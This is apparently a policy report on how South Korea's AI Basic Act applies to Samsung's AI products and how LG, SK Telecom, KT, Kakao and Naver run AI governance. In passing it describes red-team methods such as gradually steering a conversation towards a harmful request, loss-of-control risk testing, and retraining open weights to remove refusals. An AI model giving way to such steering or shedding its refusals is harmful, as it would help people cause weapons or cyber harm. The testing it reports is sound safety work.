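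| Parameters | Compute with 10 trillion tokens | Share of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion (a phone model) | 1.8 × 10^23 | 0.2% |
| 30 billion (the largest size suggested by recent Gauss names) | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8% |
| 100 billion | 6 × 10^24 | 6% |
| 1,670 billion | 1 × 10^26 | 100% |

Samsung's disclosed figure of 1 trillion data points is the best clue to how much training data Gauss used. If each data point was one token and Samsung used each once, a model would need almost 17 trillion parameters to reach the Article 32 threshold. This estimate is crude, partly because Samsung may have used some of the data many times, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for a model of Gauss's likely size to come under Article 32.

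Besides the formula, the ministry's draft guidelines of September 2025 allowed counting by statistical estimates or from logs of the computers that did the training.

Samsung could still acquire these duties by modifying another company's model. The draft notice counts fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) towards the total, and it applies the duties to any AI business whose "substantial modification" turns an uncovered model into a covered one. Suppose a supplier had used 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and Samsung used another 3 × 10^24 to adapt the model to its own products. The total would be just over the threshold. If the model also met the other two conditions, Samsung would have to assess risks from all of the training, including the part it had no control over, and the supplier would have no duties under Article 32.

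That is unlikely, since 3 × 10^24 FLOP is more than the entire training compute of the table's 30-billion-parameter model. The draft also lets companies exclude computation that did not materially improve the model. But it does not define a substantial modification or a material contribution, so a company close to the threshold could not be sure whether it was above or below it.

### Checking whether a system is high-impact (Article 33)

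Before offering an AI product, a company must make its own first judgement of whether the product is high-impact. The legal guide *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026) emphasises that this check is mandatory.

The ministry's guideline divides the check into two steps, and AI is high-impact only if it passes both. The first is whether anyone will use the AI in one of the fields that the Act lists. In CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, there are ten:

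- energy supply
- drinking water production
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- decisions with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of schoolchildren

The government can add others by decree. The company's own industry is irrelevant, since the test concerns the use of the AI.

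The second step is to decide whether the effect is serious enough. The company considers how many people the AI could affect, how badly and how often, what would happen if it failed, and how much control a person really has. A program that corrects spelling mistakes in job applications would not pass this step, whereas one that scores and ranks the applicants probably would. Putting a human in charge of the final decision does little to make the effect less serious if that person simply approves the AI's ranking.

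A company that decides its product is not high-impact should keep a record of why, because otherwise it cannot prove that it checked. If it is unsure, it can ask the science minister for an official answer. The reply can take a long time, so the company has to plan for it before a launch. The support desk offers free advice but will not decide whether a product is high-impact.

Companies find the second step difficult. High-impact AI was the second most common subject at the support desk, with 117 questions. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, said that people could reasonably disagree about what a significant effect is, and that a binding rule should define it. In September 2026 the government began revising the guideline to make the criteria more specific, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun.

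### What high-impact AI requires (Article 34)

If the AI is high-impact, the company must manage the risks, be able to explain the AI's results, protect users, keep people in control, and document what it has done. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) compares these five main duties with the equivalent European rules.

The explanation has to cover the result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. Under draft rules on human control described by Baker Botts, a company decides in advance when staff can intervene, gives them a way to interrupt the AI and trains them to recognise its limits. User protection includes testing the AI in unusual situations before launch, monitoring it in operation and compensating people it harms.

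The same drafts would require the company to keep its records for five years and to publish the main points of its plans on its website, with the name and contact details of the manager responsible. It could leave out trade secrets. For a high-impact product, Samsung would therefore have to publicly name the person in charge, which its AI Safety Framework does not do.

Under the draft decree, an operator counts as having carried out a measure if the developer has already done so and the operator does not substantially change what the system does. The draft also accepts similar measures that a company has taken under other laws.

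### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about three seconds of Samsung Electronics' 2024 revenue. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a company that breaches the rules on high-impact AI is fined only if it then disobeys a formal order from the ministry to correct the breach.

The Ministry of Science and ICT announced in November 2025 that it would wait at least a year before imposing fines, so the grace period runs until at least 22 January 2027. Until then, the ministry plans to investigate companies only in very exceptional cases, such as a death or a human rights violation.

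The duties apply during the grace period, but the penalties are suspended. If a Samsung product lacked a required label in December 2026, Samsung would be breaking the law but would not be fined. Even after the grace period ends, the fine is a weak incentive for a company of this size. Samsung would probably worry more about a public order to correct a popular phone, because of the cost of changing the software and the damage to its reputation.

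### A Galaxy feature that runs on Google's model

Suppose a customer uses a Galaxy phone to remove a stranger from a photo, and one of Google's models fills the gap. Google developed the model, and Samsung is the AI-using operator because it sells the feature as part of its phone. Samsung has to tell the customer beforehand that the feature uses generative AI. Because the customer can save and share the photo, Samsung also has to add either a visible label or a machine-readable mark with a message. If the result could pass for a real scene, the label has to be clearer.

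Samsung must also check whether its photo editing counts as high-impact AI, which it does not, because photo editing is in none of the listed fields. Article 32 mainly concerns Google. Gemini's largest versions may well exceed 10^26 FLOP, but the draft notice binds only the developer of a covered model and businesses that modify a model so that it becomes covered. Samsung neither develops nor modifies Gemini by calling it over the internet.

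This is a more definite answer than the Commitments give, because the Act assigns specific duties to the seller of such a product.

### A Gauss model

If Samsung puts a Gauss model on a phone to translate text, Samsung is the developer and has the same Article 31 duties as for the photo feature. The model is far too small for Article 32. Samsung still has to check whether the tool is high-impact, and a general translation tool would normally be ruled out at the first step. The answer could change if Samsung marketed the same model to hospitals for talking to patients, because the check depends on use.

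Samsung has so far used Gauss mostly inside the company. The law defines a developer as a business that provides the AI it has developed, so Samsung probably has no duties under the Act for a Gauss coding assistant that only Samsung Electronics' own programmers use. If it supplied the assistant to a separate group company, such as Samsung SDS, Samsung would find it harder to argue that it had not provided the assistant to anyone.

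### A health or medical product

A watch that detects an irregular heartbeat is the clearest example of a Samsung product that could be high-impact. If it legally counts as a medical device, it falls in a field the Act lists, and a missed warning could be fatal. If the watch is high-impact, Samsung would have to meet all the duties in Article 34 and tell users that the feature runs on AI. It would have to tell them even if the feature used no generative AI, because the duty to inform covers both high-impact and generative AI.

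Samsung could probably reuse much of the safety work it had done under medical-device law. It would still need to explain in plain terms what the AI looks for, and decide how people supervise it when it runs on a customer's watch. Samsung's staff can't review every reading, but they can monitor error reports, withdraw a faulty update and tell users when to see a doctor.

A feature that turns sleep data into a few tips, by contrast, may not be a medical device, and bad advice about bedtime is unlikely to do serious harm. Samsung still has to check, and would be wise to record its reasons, particularly if it later adds advice about symptoms or medicines.

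### Hiring software

Hiring is the hardest case. Suppose Samsung buys a program that scores applicants and invites the top tenth to an interview. The program is used in a listed field and effectively decides who is rejected, so it is probably high-impact. 정's guide gives a similar example, a car-parts maker that uses AI to select applicants.

But the duties apply to AI businesses, and Samsung would be using the program for its own recruitment, not offering it to customers. On a strict reading, the supplier would have to manage the risks, and Samsung would only be its client. One argument against this reading is that the applicants are not Samsung employees, and the decision affects them more than anyone. Samsung could avoid much of the uncertainty by requiring the supplier to provide its high-impact assessment and the evidence for it, which the guide recommends to any company that buys AI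 from a supplier.

If Samsung developed the program itself and provided it to its affiliates, it would be the developer and the duties would clearly apply.

### An internal tool

The Act requires little of Samsung when its employees use AI tools for internal work, such as summarising a report. Such use does not by itself make a company an AI-using operator, and Article 31 has an exception for it. Laws on personal data, copyright and trade secrets still apply.

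This leaves out a growing share of Samsung's AI. In June 2026 the group announced that it would introduce AI across all its affiliates' work, according to Samil PwC's *AI 생태계 속 한국의 경쟁력 제고 방안* (2026). The Act will apply to little of this AI unless the tools start making decisions about people or become part of something Samsung sells.

### Article 32 compared with the Commitments

Article 32 and the Commitments both concern the most powerful models and require risk assessment and mitigation throughout a model's life. They differ on the three points where Samsung's AI Safety Framework is weakest.

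| | The Commitments | Article 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Those that meet the three conditions |
| Purpose of the threshold | Marks a risk as intolerable without safeguards | Determines which models bring duties |
| Who sets the threshold | Each company | The government |
| If no mitigation is sufficient | The company does not develop or deploy the model | No specific duty to halt |
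| Publication | The company publishes its safety framework | The company submits results to the minister |
| Incident reports | None required | Within 24 hours, 7 days and 15 days, under the draft notice |
| Penalty | None | Fines of up to 30 million won, after the grace period |

The word "threshold" is misleading here because the Commitments and the AI Basic Act use it differently. Under the Commitments, a company whose model crosses a threshold must add safeguards or stop. The Act's threshold of 10^26 FLOP only requires the developer to start managing and reporting risks, and a model that crosses it may be safe.

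A compute threshold is much easier to check. Anyone with the training records can calculate the figure, whereas testers can argue for months about whether a model helps someone make a weapon. But compute is an increasingly poor guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of training. The ministry's review group began work on possible improvements to the Act in March 2026, and BSA, a member, expects it to discuss whether cumulative compute is still an appropriate measure.

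The Act is clearly weaker than the Commitments on halting a model. A developer must mitigate the risks of a covered model, but Article 32 sets no level of remaining risk at which the developer must give the model up. The September 2025 drafts called for companies to stop or reverse a faulty release after an incident where necessary. That could limit the damage, but the Commitments require a company to make the decision about halting before release, and if necessary during training.

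Under Article 32, the minister may learn much more than the public learns from a typical safety framework, but outsiders have no right to see what the company submitted. Only the high-impact rules require publication on a website, and those depend on how people use the AI, not on how powerful it is.

Samsung could therefore train a covered model, follow Article 32 and still break the promise it made in Seoul by publishing no thresholds. A company could also publish an excellent framework and still breach the Act by reporting an incident two days late. Article 32 requires nothing for Samsung's current models, so the Act does not fill the gaps in Samsung's framework.

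### Pending bills and the November 2026 decision

Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). The bill closest to the Commitments, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the current Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for high-risk models.

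State designation could cover a dangerous model that had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and the government would make the first judgement instead of the company. It would probably not affect Gauss at its present level. How much it would add to Article 32 depends on what the government could then require, especially whether it could delay or prohibit a release.

Other bills would affect Samsung sooner. One from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party would require businesses to set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. That would naturally apply to a phone assistant that can open a customer's messages or make a payment. A bill from Ahn Cheol-soo would split the labelling duty, so that the developer (Google, for the edited photo) adds the machine-readable mark and the service provider (Samsung) adds the visible one. Another bill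 would exempt simple editing help, such as colour correction, from labelling.

A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would extend the high-impact AI category to systems that strongly influence how employers assign jobs and tasks or manage staff. This could matter to Samsung as an employer, but the uncertainty about internal use would remain unless the bill also settled who has the duties.

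On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee adopted principles for all AI legislation. Ministries should first amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law, or adjust the rules made under these laws, and write a new law only where that is not enough. The committee was responding to a sharp rise in AI bills. Assembly members had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

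For companies, the committee wants to clarify existing rules instead of adding duties. That favours the labelling bills and a clearer definition of high-impact AI over a Korean version of the promise to halt. The committee will still consider separate laws for defence and national security, which the Act does not cover, and possibly for fields such as AI data centres. It also supports rapid legislation if AI misuse creates a real danger to life, safety or basic rights that existing laws cannot address.

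Outside the Assembly, the government is also working on a national AI safety master plan. On 30 September the science ministry announced a working group of officials and private-sector members to prepare it, as 이데일리's *‘국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜’ 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동* (2026) reports. The plan would not itself bind Samsung, but it could influence the ministry's notices and guidelines.

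## How Korean business groups run AI governance under the Act

LG never signed the Commitments, but it tests its AI models for three dangers that Samsung's framework leaves out: helping with weapons, helping with cyberattacks and loss of control. LG, SK Telecom, KT, Kakao and Naver do not appear to have set a threshold that would stop a release. The changes these companies have linked to the AI Basic Act are mostly checklists, training, advisory bodies and reviews of individual services.

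Samsung, LG and SK are chaebol, controlled by the Lee, Koo and Chey families. KT is a former state telephone company with no controlling family. Kakao and Naver are internet companies. Kakao's founder, Kim Beom-su, is still its largest shareholder, while Naver's founder owns only a small stake.

In the table, "not stated" means that the company's cited accounts give no clear answer. The company may still have internal rules on the subject.

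| Company | Who decides on AI risk | Review before launch | Main publications | Severe risks and thresholds | Outside check | Change linked to the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | Ethics committee of executives | Impact assessment of every project | Annual report with results | Names severe risks, no threshold | Outside red teams | Risk-based assessments planned from 2026 |
| SK Telecom | Chief privacy officer | Self-check, then a governance team and red team | Sustainability report | Not stated | About 100 evaluators at a trade fair | Staff campaign, improved review process |
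| KT | Chief responsible AI officer | Reviews during development | Annual report, technical report | Has a list of risks, no threshold stated | Advisory committee | Assessment method based partly on the Act |
| Kakao | Group ethics subcommittee | Not stated | Group ethics report | Not stated | Advisory panel of seven | New advisory panel |
| Naver | Board | Impact assessment of high-impact services | Safety framework | None | Advice from experts | Framework rewritten around services |
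| Samsung Electronics | Governance council, with unclear reporting lines | Tests and red teaming, no stated power to block | Safety framework, sustainability report | None | Certificate for appliances | Not stated |

### LG

LG AI Research, the LG group's shared laboratory, develops the EXAONE family of models. According to its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026), a committee of the laboratory's own executives makes the final decision on ethical issues. An ethics office and a safety task force sit below the committee. The task force, formed in 2025, brings together specialists in ethics, policy, models and services. Ethics officers from the main LG companies also meet every quarter to compare problems and new regulations.

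Each project team at LG must complete an ethical impact assessment. The team describes its project, turns possible risks into concrete scenarios, and agrees on measures against them, each with a priority, a deadline and a person responsible. At the end, it checks whether it has carried out the measures. A team that skips the assessment cannot move its project to the next stage in LG's project-management system.

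In 2025 LG assessed about 60 projects and found 219 potential risks. Data problems, such as unrepresentative or copyrighted training data, made up 60% of them. By the time the projects finished, the teams had carried out 82% of the planned measures, up from 81% a year earlier. LG attributes most of the unfinished measures to postponed projects and work carried over to a later phase. A project can therefore finish with some of its safety measures outstanding, and LG does not break the figure down by priority, so the public can't tell whether any of those measures were urgent. Samsung's 2026 report has no figures of this kind.

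LG works on severe risks separately from these assessments. Its list of 226 risk categories includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on power grids, and loss of control over AI. Sixty of the categories concern Korean sensitivities, such as relations with North Korea and distortions of history. Internal and outside red teams attack the models in six languages, for instance by gradually leading a conversation towards a harmful request. LG uses their findings to train the models to refuse such requests.

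To measure the result, LG built a benchmark of 2,260 items, with at least ten for each category. A response fails if it breaks any of five criteria. The K-EXAONE model scored 96.1%, ahead of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 92.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 at 73.0%. LG designed both the list of categories and the benchmark, though it calls this independent validation. K-EXAONE's score implies roughly 88 inappropriate responses, and the published scores do not show whether any concerned weapons.

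The benchmark also tests only a model's responses, so a model capable of explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen would pass if it refused to. LG lets anyone download K-EXAONE's weights, and a user could retrain the model to stop refusing. LG could turn the benchmark into a threshold by setting a pass mark for the weapons categories and promising to withhold any model that missed it. The benchmark would need many more than ten items per category for the result to mean much, and LG would also need a separate test of the model's underlying abilities.

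Two other LG companies have their own AI governance. LG Electronics, which competes with Samsung in home appliances, has an AI office and an executive committee. Its developers must complete checklists that vary by country and by the company's legal role. The company signed an agreement with Korea's AI Safety Institute in June 2025, whereas Samsung's accounts of its AI ethics work do not mention the institute. The telecom company LG U+ uses a 40-item checklist and red teaming before it approves a service. In June 2025 it obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering all its AI services, a much wider scope than Samsung's certificate for appliances.

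Some of LG's outside checks are more independent than others. LG Electronics' home hub, ThinQ On, was the first AI product to receive an ethics certificate from the engineering association IEEE. LG AI Research, a sister company, did the assessment, although IEEE's standards body then verified it.

### SK Telecom and KT

SK Telecom put its chief privacy officer in charge of AI governance in December 2025, a month before the Act took effect. On the day the law took effect, the company began an internal campaign called "Good AI" and sent employees a summary of its main provisions, Digital Today reports. It also improved the process for using its AI Governance Portal, a website where developers register new projects.

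A developer at SK Telecom who starts work on an AI service registers it in the company's AI governance portal and answers questions about whether it handles customer data, will be used in health care or finance, or could produce deepfakes. The portal then assigns a risk rating and a checklist, which is longer for riskier projects. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Enhancing Trust in AI Services"... SK Telecom Launches 'AI Governance Portal'*, the business team first checks its own service against more than 60 items. A governance team and a red team then review it and can require improvements. This process is clearer than Samsung's framework, under which the developers choose the remedy.

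The reported questions closely match the Act's rules on high-impact AI and labelling. None of them is about whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network.

SK Telecom has also let outsiders attack its largest model, A.X K1. The company announced that about 100 evaluators would test the model for discriminatory answers, privacy violations and other misuse in Barcelona on 3 March 2026, at an event run by the mobile industry association GSMA and the data company Selectstar (SKT, 2026). A single day at a trade fair is too short to establish whether a model has dangerous scientific or hacking abilities, which can take specialists weeks. Samsung has disclosed no similar test of Gauss.

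KT created a Responsible AI Center in April 2024 and appointed a chief responsible AI officer to lead it. An outside committee of academics, start-ups and industry experts supports the officer, according to GSMA's *Executive Sponsorship*. KT reviews its AI during normal development because problems are cheaper to fix then than after launch.

KT has published more technical material than SK Telecom. *Responsible AI Technical Report* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an assessment method that KT developed after analysing the Act and international rules, with a list of risks adapted to Korea. With the report, KT released SafetyGuard, a filter that blocks harmful responses from AI models in real time. Other developers can use it too, so it may improve safety beyond KT's own services.

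Privacy law helps explain why a telecom company would run AI governance through its privacy office. Telecom companies hold data on tens of millions of customers and can be fined heavily for breaches. Korea's privacy regulator, PIPC (2026), fined KT 53.979 billion won over data breaches, about 1,800 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. A privacy officer already has the staff and authority to examine a new service, but may know little about biological weapons or models that evade human control.

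### Kakao and Naver

Kakao, which runs Korea's dominant messaging app, manages AI ethics across the group. A subcommittee under the group's sustainability committee meets the ethics leads of the main affiliates every month, according to 카카오 (2024). Kakao's annual report on technology ethics describes the affiliates separately, including the bank, the taxi service and the health care company. Readers can therefore compare companies that use AI for very different purposes, but they cannot use Samsung's report to compare its sister companies in this way.

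In July 2026 Kakao announced an advisory panel of seven outside experts in fields such as AI safety, law and children's rights. Lee (2026), in *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics*, reports that the company set it up partly in response to the Act and promised to make its activities public. One member, Kim Myung-ju, heads Korea's AI Safety Institute, so Kakao can get expert advice on severe risks. But the panel advises on policy and has no reported power to test a model or delay a launch, and Kim could face a conflict of interest if the institute ever had to evaluate Kakao's models.

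An independent compliance committee monitors Kakao, as the Samsung Compliance Committee does Samsung. Kakao's committee held a workshop with about 30 representatives of the affiliates on 8 June 2026, five months before the Samsung committee's workshop on AI. The agenda included strengthening AI governance, according to Kim (2026) in *Kakao Compliance Committee Accelerates Efforts to Enhance Compliance Management*.

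Naver made the largest change when it rewrote its safety framework in 2026 and dropped loss of control and biochemical weapons. The Act did not require Naver to drop these risks, and the company also had commercial reasons for concentrating on services. Still, the rewrite is the clearest case of a Korean company reorganising its safety policy around the Act and saying less about severe risks.

### Why the groups differ

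Family control explains little about how Korean business groups run AI governance. LG and Samsung are both chaebol, but LG publishes far more about its governance. KT has no controlling family, yet its AI governance is more like that of SK Telecom, a chaebol company in the same business, than that of Kakao or Naver.

Signing the Commitments does not explain the differences either. Samsung and Naver, the two Korean signatories, name no severe risks in their current frameworks, while LG, which signed only the Seoul AI Business Pledge, names several.

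How much each company publishes about AI safety seems to depend more on what it does with its models than on its ownership. LG offers EXAONE to developers around the world, so a good safety record helps it attract users. SK Telecom promotes A.X K1 as a national AI model and wants outsiders to trust it. Samsung has used Gauss mainly inside the company and buys much of its consumer AI from Google, so it has less to gain from publishing safety results. This is an inference from a handful of companies.

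### Compliance in the first year

Most questions companies ask about the Act concern labelling and classification. These topics accounted for 329 of the 461 online consultations at the science ministry's support desk by September 2026, leaving 132 for everything else, including the safety duties for very large models.

Part of the confusion comes from the rules. A legal expert quoted by 조 pointed out that the ministry's guideline distinguishes visible from invisible marks, while the Act does not. The expert also argued that a model's developer should have to add the invisible mark, because it has the technical means and a company that only uses the model often does not.

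Lawyers also disagree with some companies' assumptions about what counts as high-impact AI. Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee raised several unclear cases at a seminar on 16 November, ZDNet Korea reported. The Act covers loan assessments, but it is unclear whether it also covers setting insurance premiums or automated share trading. It covers hiring, but perhaps not other decisions about staff. If an employee makes the final decision after seeing an AI score, someone has to work out how much the score influenced it.

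Kang argued only that companies should be able to predict which of these uses count as high-impact, not that all of them should. Some companies are considering a "medium-risk" category of their own for services that fall outside the legal definition but could still harm consumers. Creating one would be a sensible use of the grace period, since it doesn't depend on how the ministry settles the definition.

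이 (2026), in *AI 사고, 집단소송으로 번질 수도…CEO가 직접 챙겨야*, reports a proposal from another lawyer, Yoo Chang-ha of the firm LIN, for an AI risk committee under the chief executive's direct control, with one officer responsible for legal matters and another for AI. Over about 90 days, a company would list its AI products, determine its legal role for each, check them against the ministry's guidelines and write down its procedures. It would also plan how its privacy, security and AI officers would respond jointly to incidents, and prepare a way to switch off high-impact AI that behaves unexpectedly.

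Yoo is mainly concerned about lawsuits. The National Assembly is discussing wider use of class actions, and a claim by thousands of customers could cost a company far more than the 30 million won fine. Yoo expects courts to ask whether the company did its best to obey the law, named someone responsible and kept written evidence of its checks. Samsung already has an AI committee chaired by a chief executive, so it meets part of this advice. There is no public information on whether it keeps records that would persuade a court.

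### The Federation's 19 requests

The Federation of Korean Industries, the main lobby for large companies, announced on 29 October 2026 that it had sent the science ministry 19 proposals to improve the Act. Busan Ilbo, a daily newspaper, describes the most important ones.

The first concerns AI that a company builds for its own staff and affiliates. The Federation says the Act does not make clear whether such a company has the same duties as one that sells AI to the public. The problem is greatest in business groups, because affiliates that share a tool are legally separate companies. The Federation wants the government to treat in-house AI differently unless it is high-impact, and to count shared use between affiliates as internal if the tool meets security and management requirements.

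The Federation's proposal would help Samsung directly, because Samsung could share its Gauss coding assistant with Samsung SDS as an internal tool. The request is reasonable for such tools, since programmers hardly need a label to tell them their coding assistant is AI. The proposal keeps the stricter rules for high-impact AI, such as a system that rejects job applicants, where the request would be much less reasonable.

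The Federation also wants to divide duties between the developer of an AI system and the company that builds a service on it. A company that turned a general office tool into high-impact AI would be responsible for managing the risks, not the original developer. That is fair when the developer could not have foreseen the new use, but less fair if a defect in the original model caused the harm, because the service company may be unable to find or fix it.

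Another proposal would end companies' duty to publish on a website how they meet their high-impact obligations. The Federation argues that much of this information is core technology, so companies could publish little of it anyway. Instead, developers would have to give service companies information on risk management, explanations and user protection. At present, they only have to try. Service companies would benefit, but the public would lose the Act's main source of published information about high-impact AI. The ministry could require both kinds of disclosure, since the draft rules already let companies leave out trade secrets.

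The Federation's complaint about the definition of generative AI is stronger. The Act defines it as AI that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data to produce results. On a broad reading, this could include a program that predicts a probability or recommends a film, and the company offering it would have to label its output as AI-made. The Federation wants to limit the term to AI meant to create content such as text, images and video. This would remove labels that are of little use to customers, without affecting the labelling of deepfakes.

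For drug companies, the Federation asks the government to state explicitly that AI for analysing research data or predicting toxicity before human trials is not high-impact. It also wants a single office where these companies can get the views of both the health ministry and the drug regulator.

Finally, it wants the ministry to finish its own rules. The ministry published a draft notice on high-impact duties in March and one on the safety of very large models in July. By the end of October it had issued neither in final form, so companies could hardly prepare for these duties in detail.

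The government does not appear to have answered the requests one by one. A week later, the National AI Strategy Committee adopted its principles for AI legislation. The Electronic Times reported that Ha Jung-woo, the committee's standing vice-chair, said the aim was to make the rules predictable for companies and help the public feel secure, but that does not settle whether companies may publish less.

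### People affected by AI decisions

Some critics worry that the same unclear wording could harm people outside the company. Kang's main example is a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The bank provides its customers with loans, not AI, so it could argue that it is neither an AI developer nor an AI-using operator under the Act. It might then conclude that it doesn't have to tell applicants that AI assessed their applications.

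An applicant who does not know that the bank used AI cannot easily challenge the result. Suppose the AI wrongly treats a short gap between jobs as a sign of unreliability. An applicant who knew about the AI could ask what information it had used and point out the mistake, while one who received only a refusal would probably blame their income and apply elsewhere. Kang wants lawmakers to rule out the interpretation that the Act exempts the bank, but did not claim that it does.

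This concern is compatible with the Federation's first request, because what matters is whom the AI affects, not where the company runs it. The government could exempt an internal coding assistant and still cover an internal system that makes serious decisions about applicants, customers or employees.

Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, sees a gap in what happens after an accident. An AI agent can take many steps in a short time, so investigators may struggle to find the one that went wrong. A model might also work properly when its developer supplies it but become faulty after a later update, which makes it harder to decide who should pay. Jeong wants developers and service companies to have separate responsibilities and to keep records that let others reconstruct an accident.

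Jeong argues that the Act contains too little on compensation and that lawmakers should connect it to existing liability law and insurance. Jeong also advises against adding rules merely because problems seem likely, and wants the government to estimate each rule's benefits and costs first.

Some members of the Assembly want to protect more people now. Besides the bill on AI that manages workers, 안 describes one that would add children and teenagers to the groups the government must develop policies to protect. Neither bill addresses the bank in Kang's example.

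### Labelling or severe risks

The Act is pushing companies mainly towards labels, classification and records. Most questions at the support desk are about these, as are SK Telecom's project questionnaire and the lawyers' advice. They are also the duties that apply to ordinary products now on sale, so companies have good reason to deal with them first.

The Act's rules on the most powerful models probably don't apply to any of these groups yet. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, according to the company's 2025 sustainability report. By the usual formula, training all of them on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. LG's K-EXAONE, with 236 billion parameters, would reach about 14% of the threshold on the same assumption. The companies may have used more data, but SK Telecom would have needed about 32 trillion tokens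 to reach the threshold.

The paperwork has some safety value. A company that lists all its AI systems, names someone responsible for each and can switch them off is better prepared for a serious incident. KT's filter and LG's red teaming also show that companies preparing for the Act can do real technical work. But KT's centre, LG's impact assessments and Kakao's ethics rules all began before the Assembly passed the Act, so the Act did not prompt all of this work.

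LG's tests for weapons and loss-of-control risks go well beyond what the Act requires for a model of K-EXAONE's likely training compute. Samsung could add similar tests to the reviews it already runs, and SK Telecom could add a few questions to its portal. The Act would not require either company to do so, or to withhold a model that failed.
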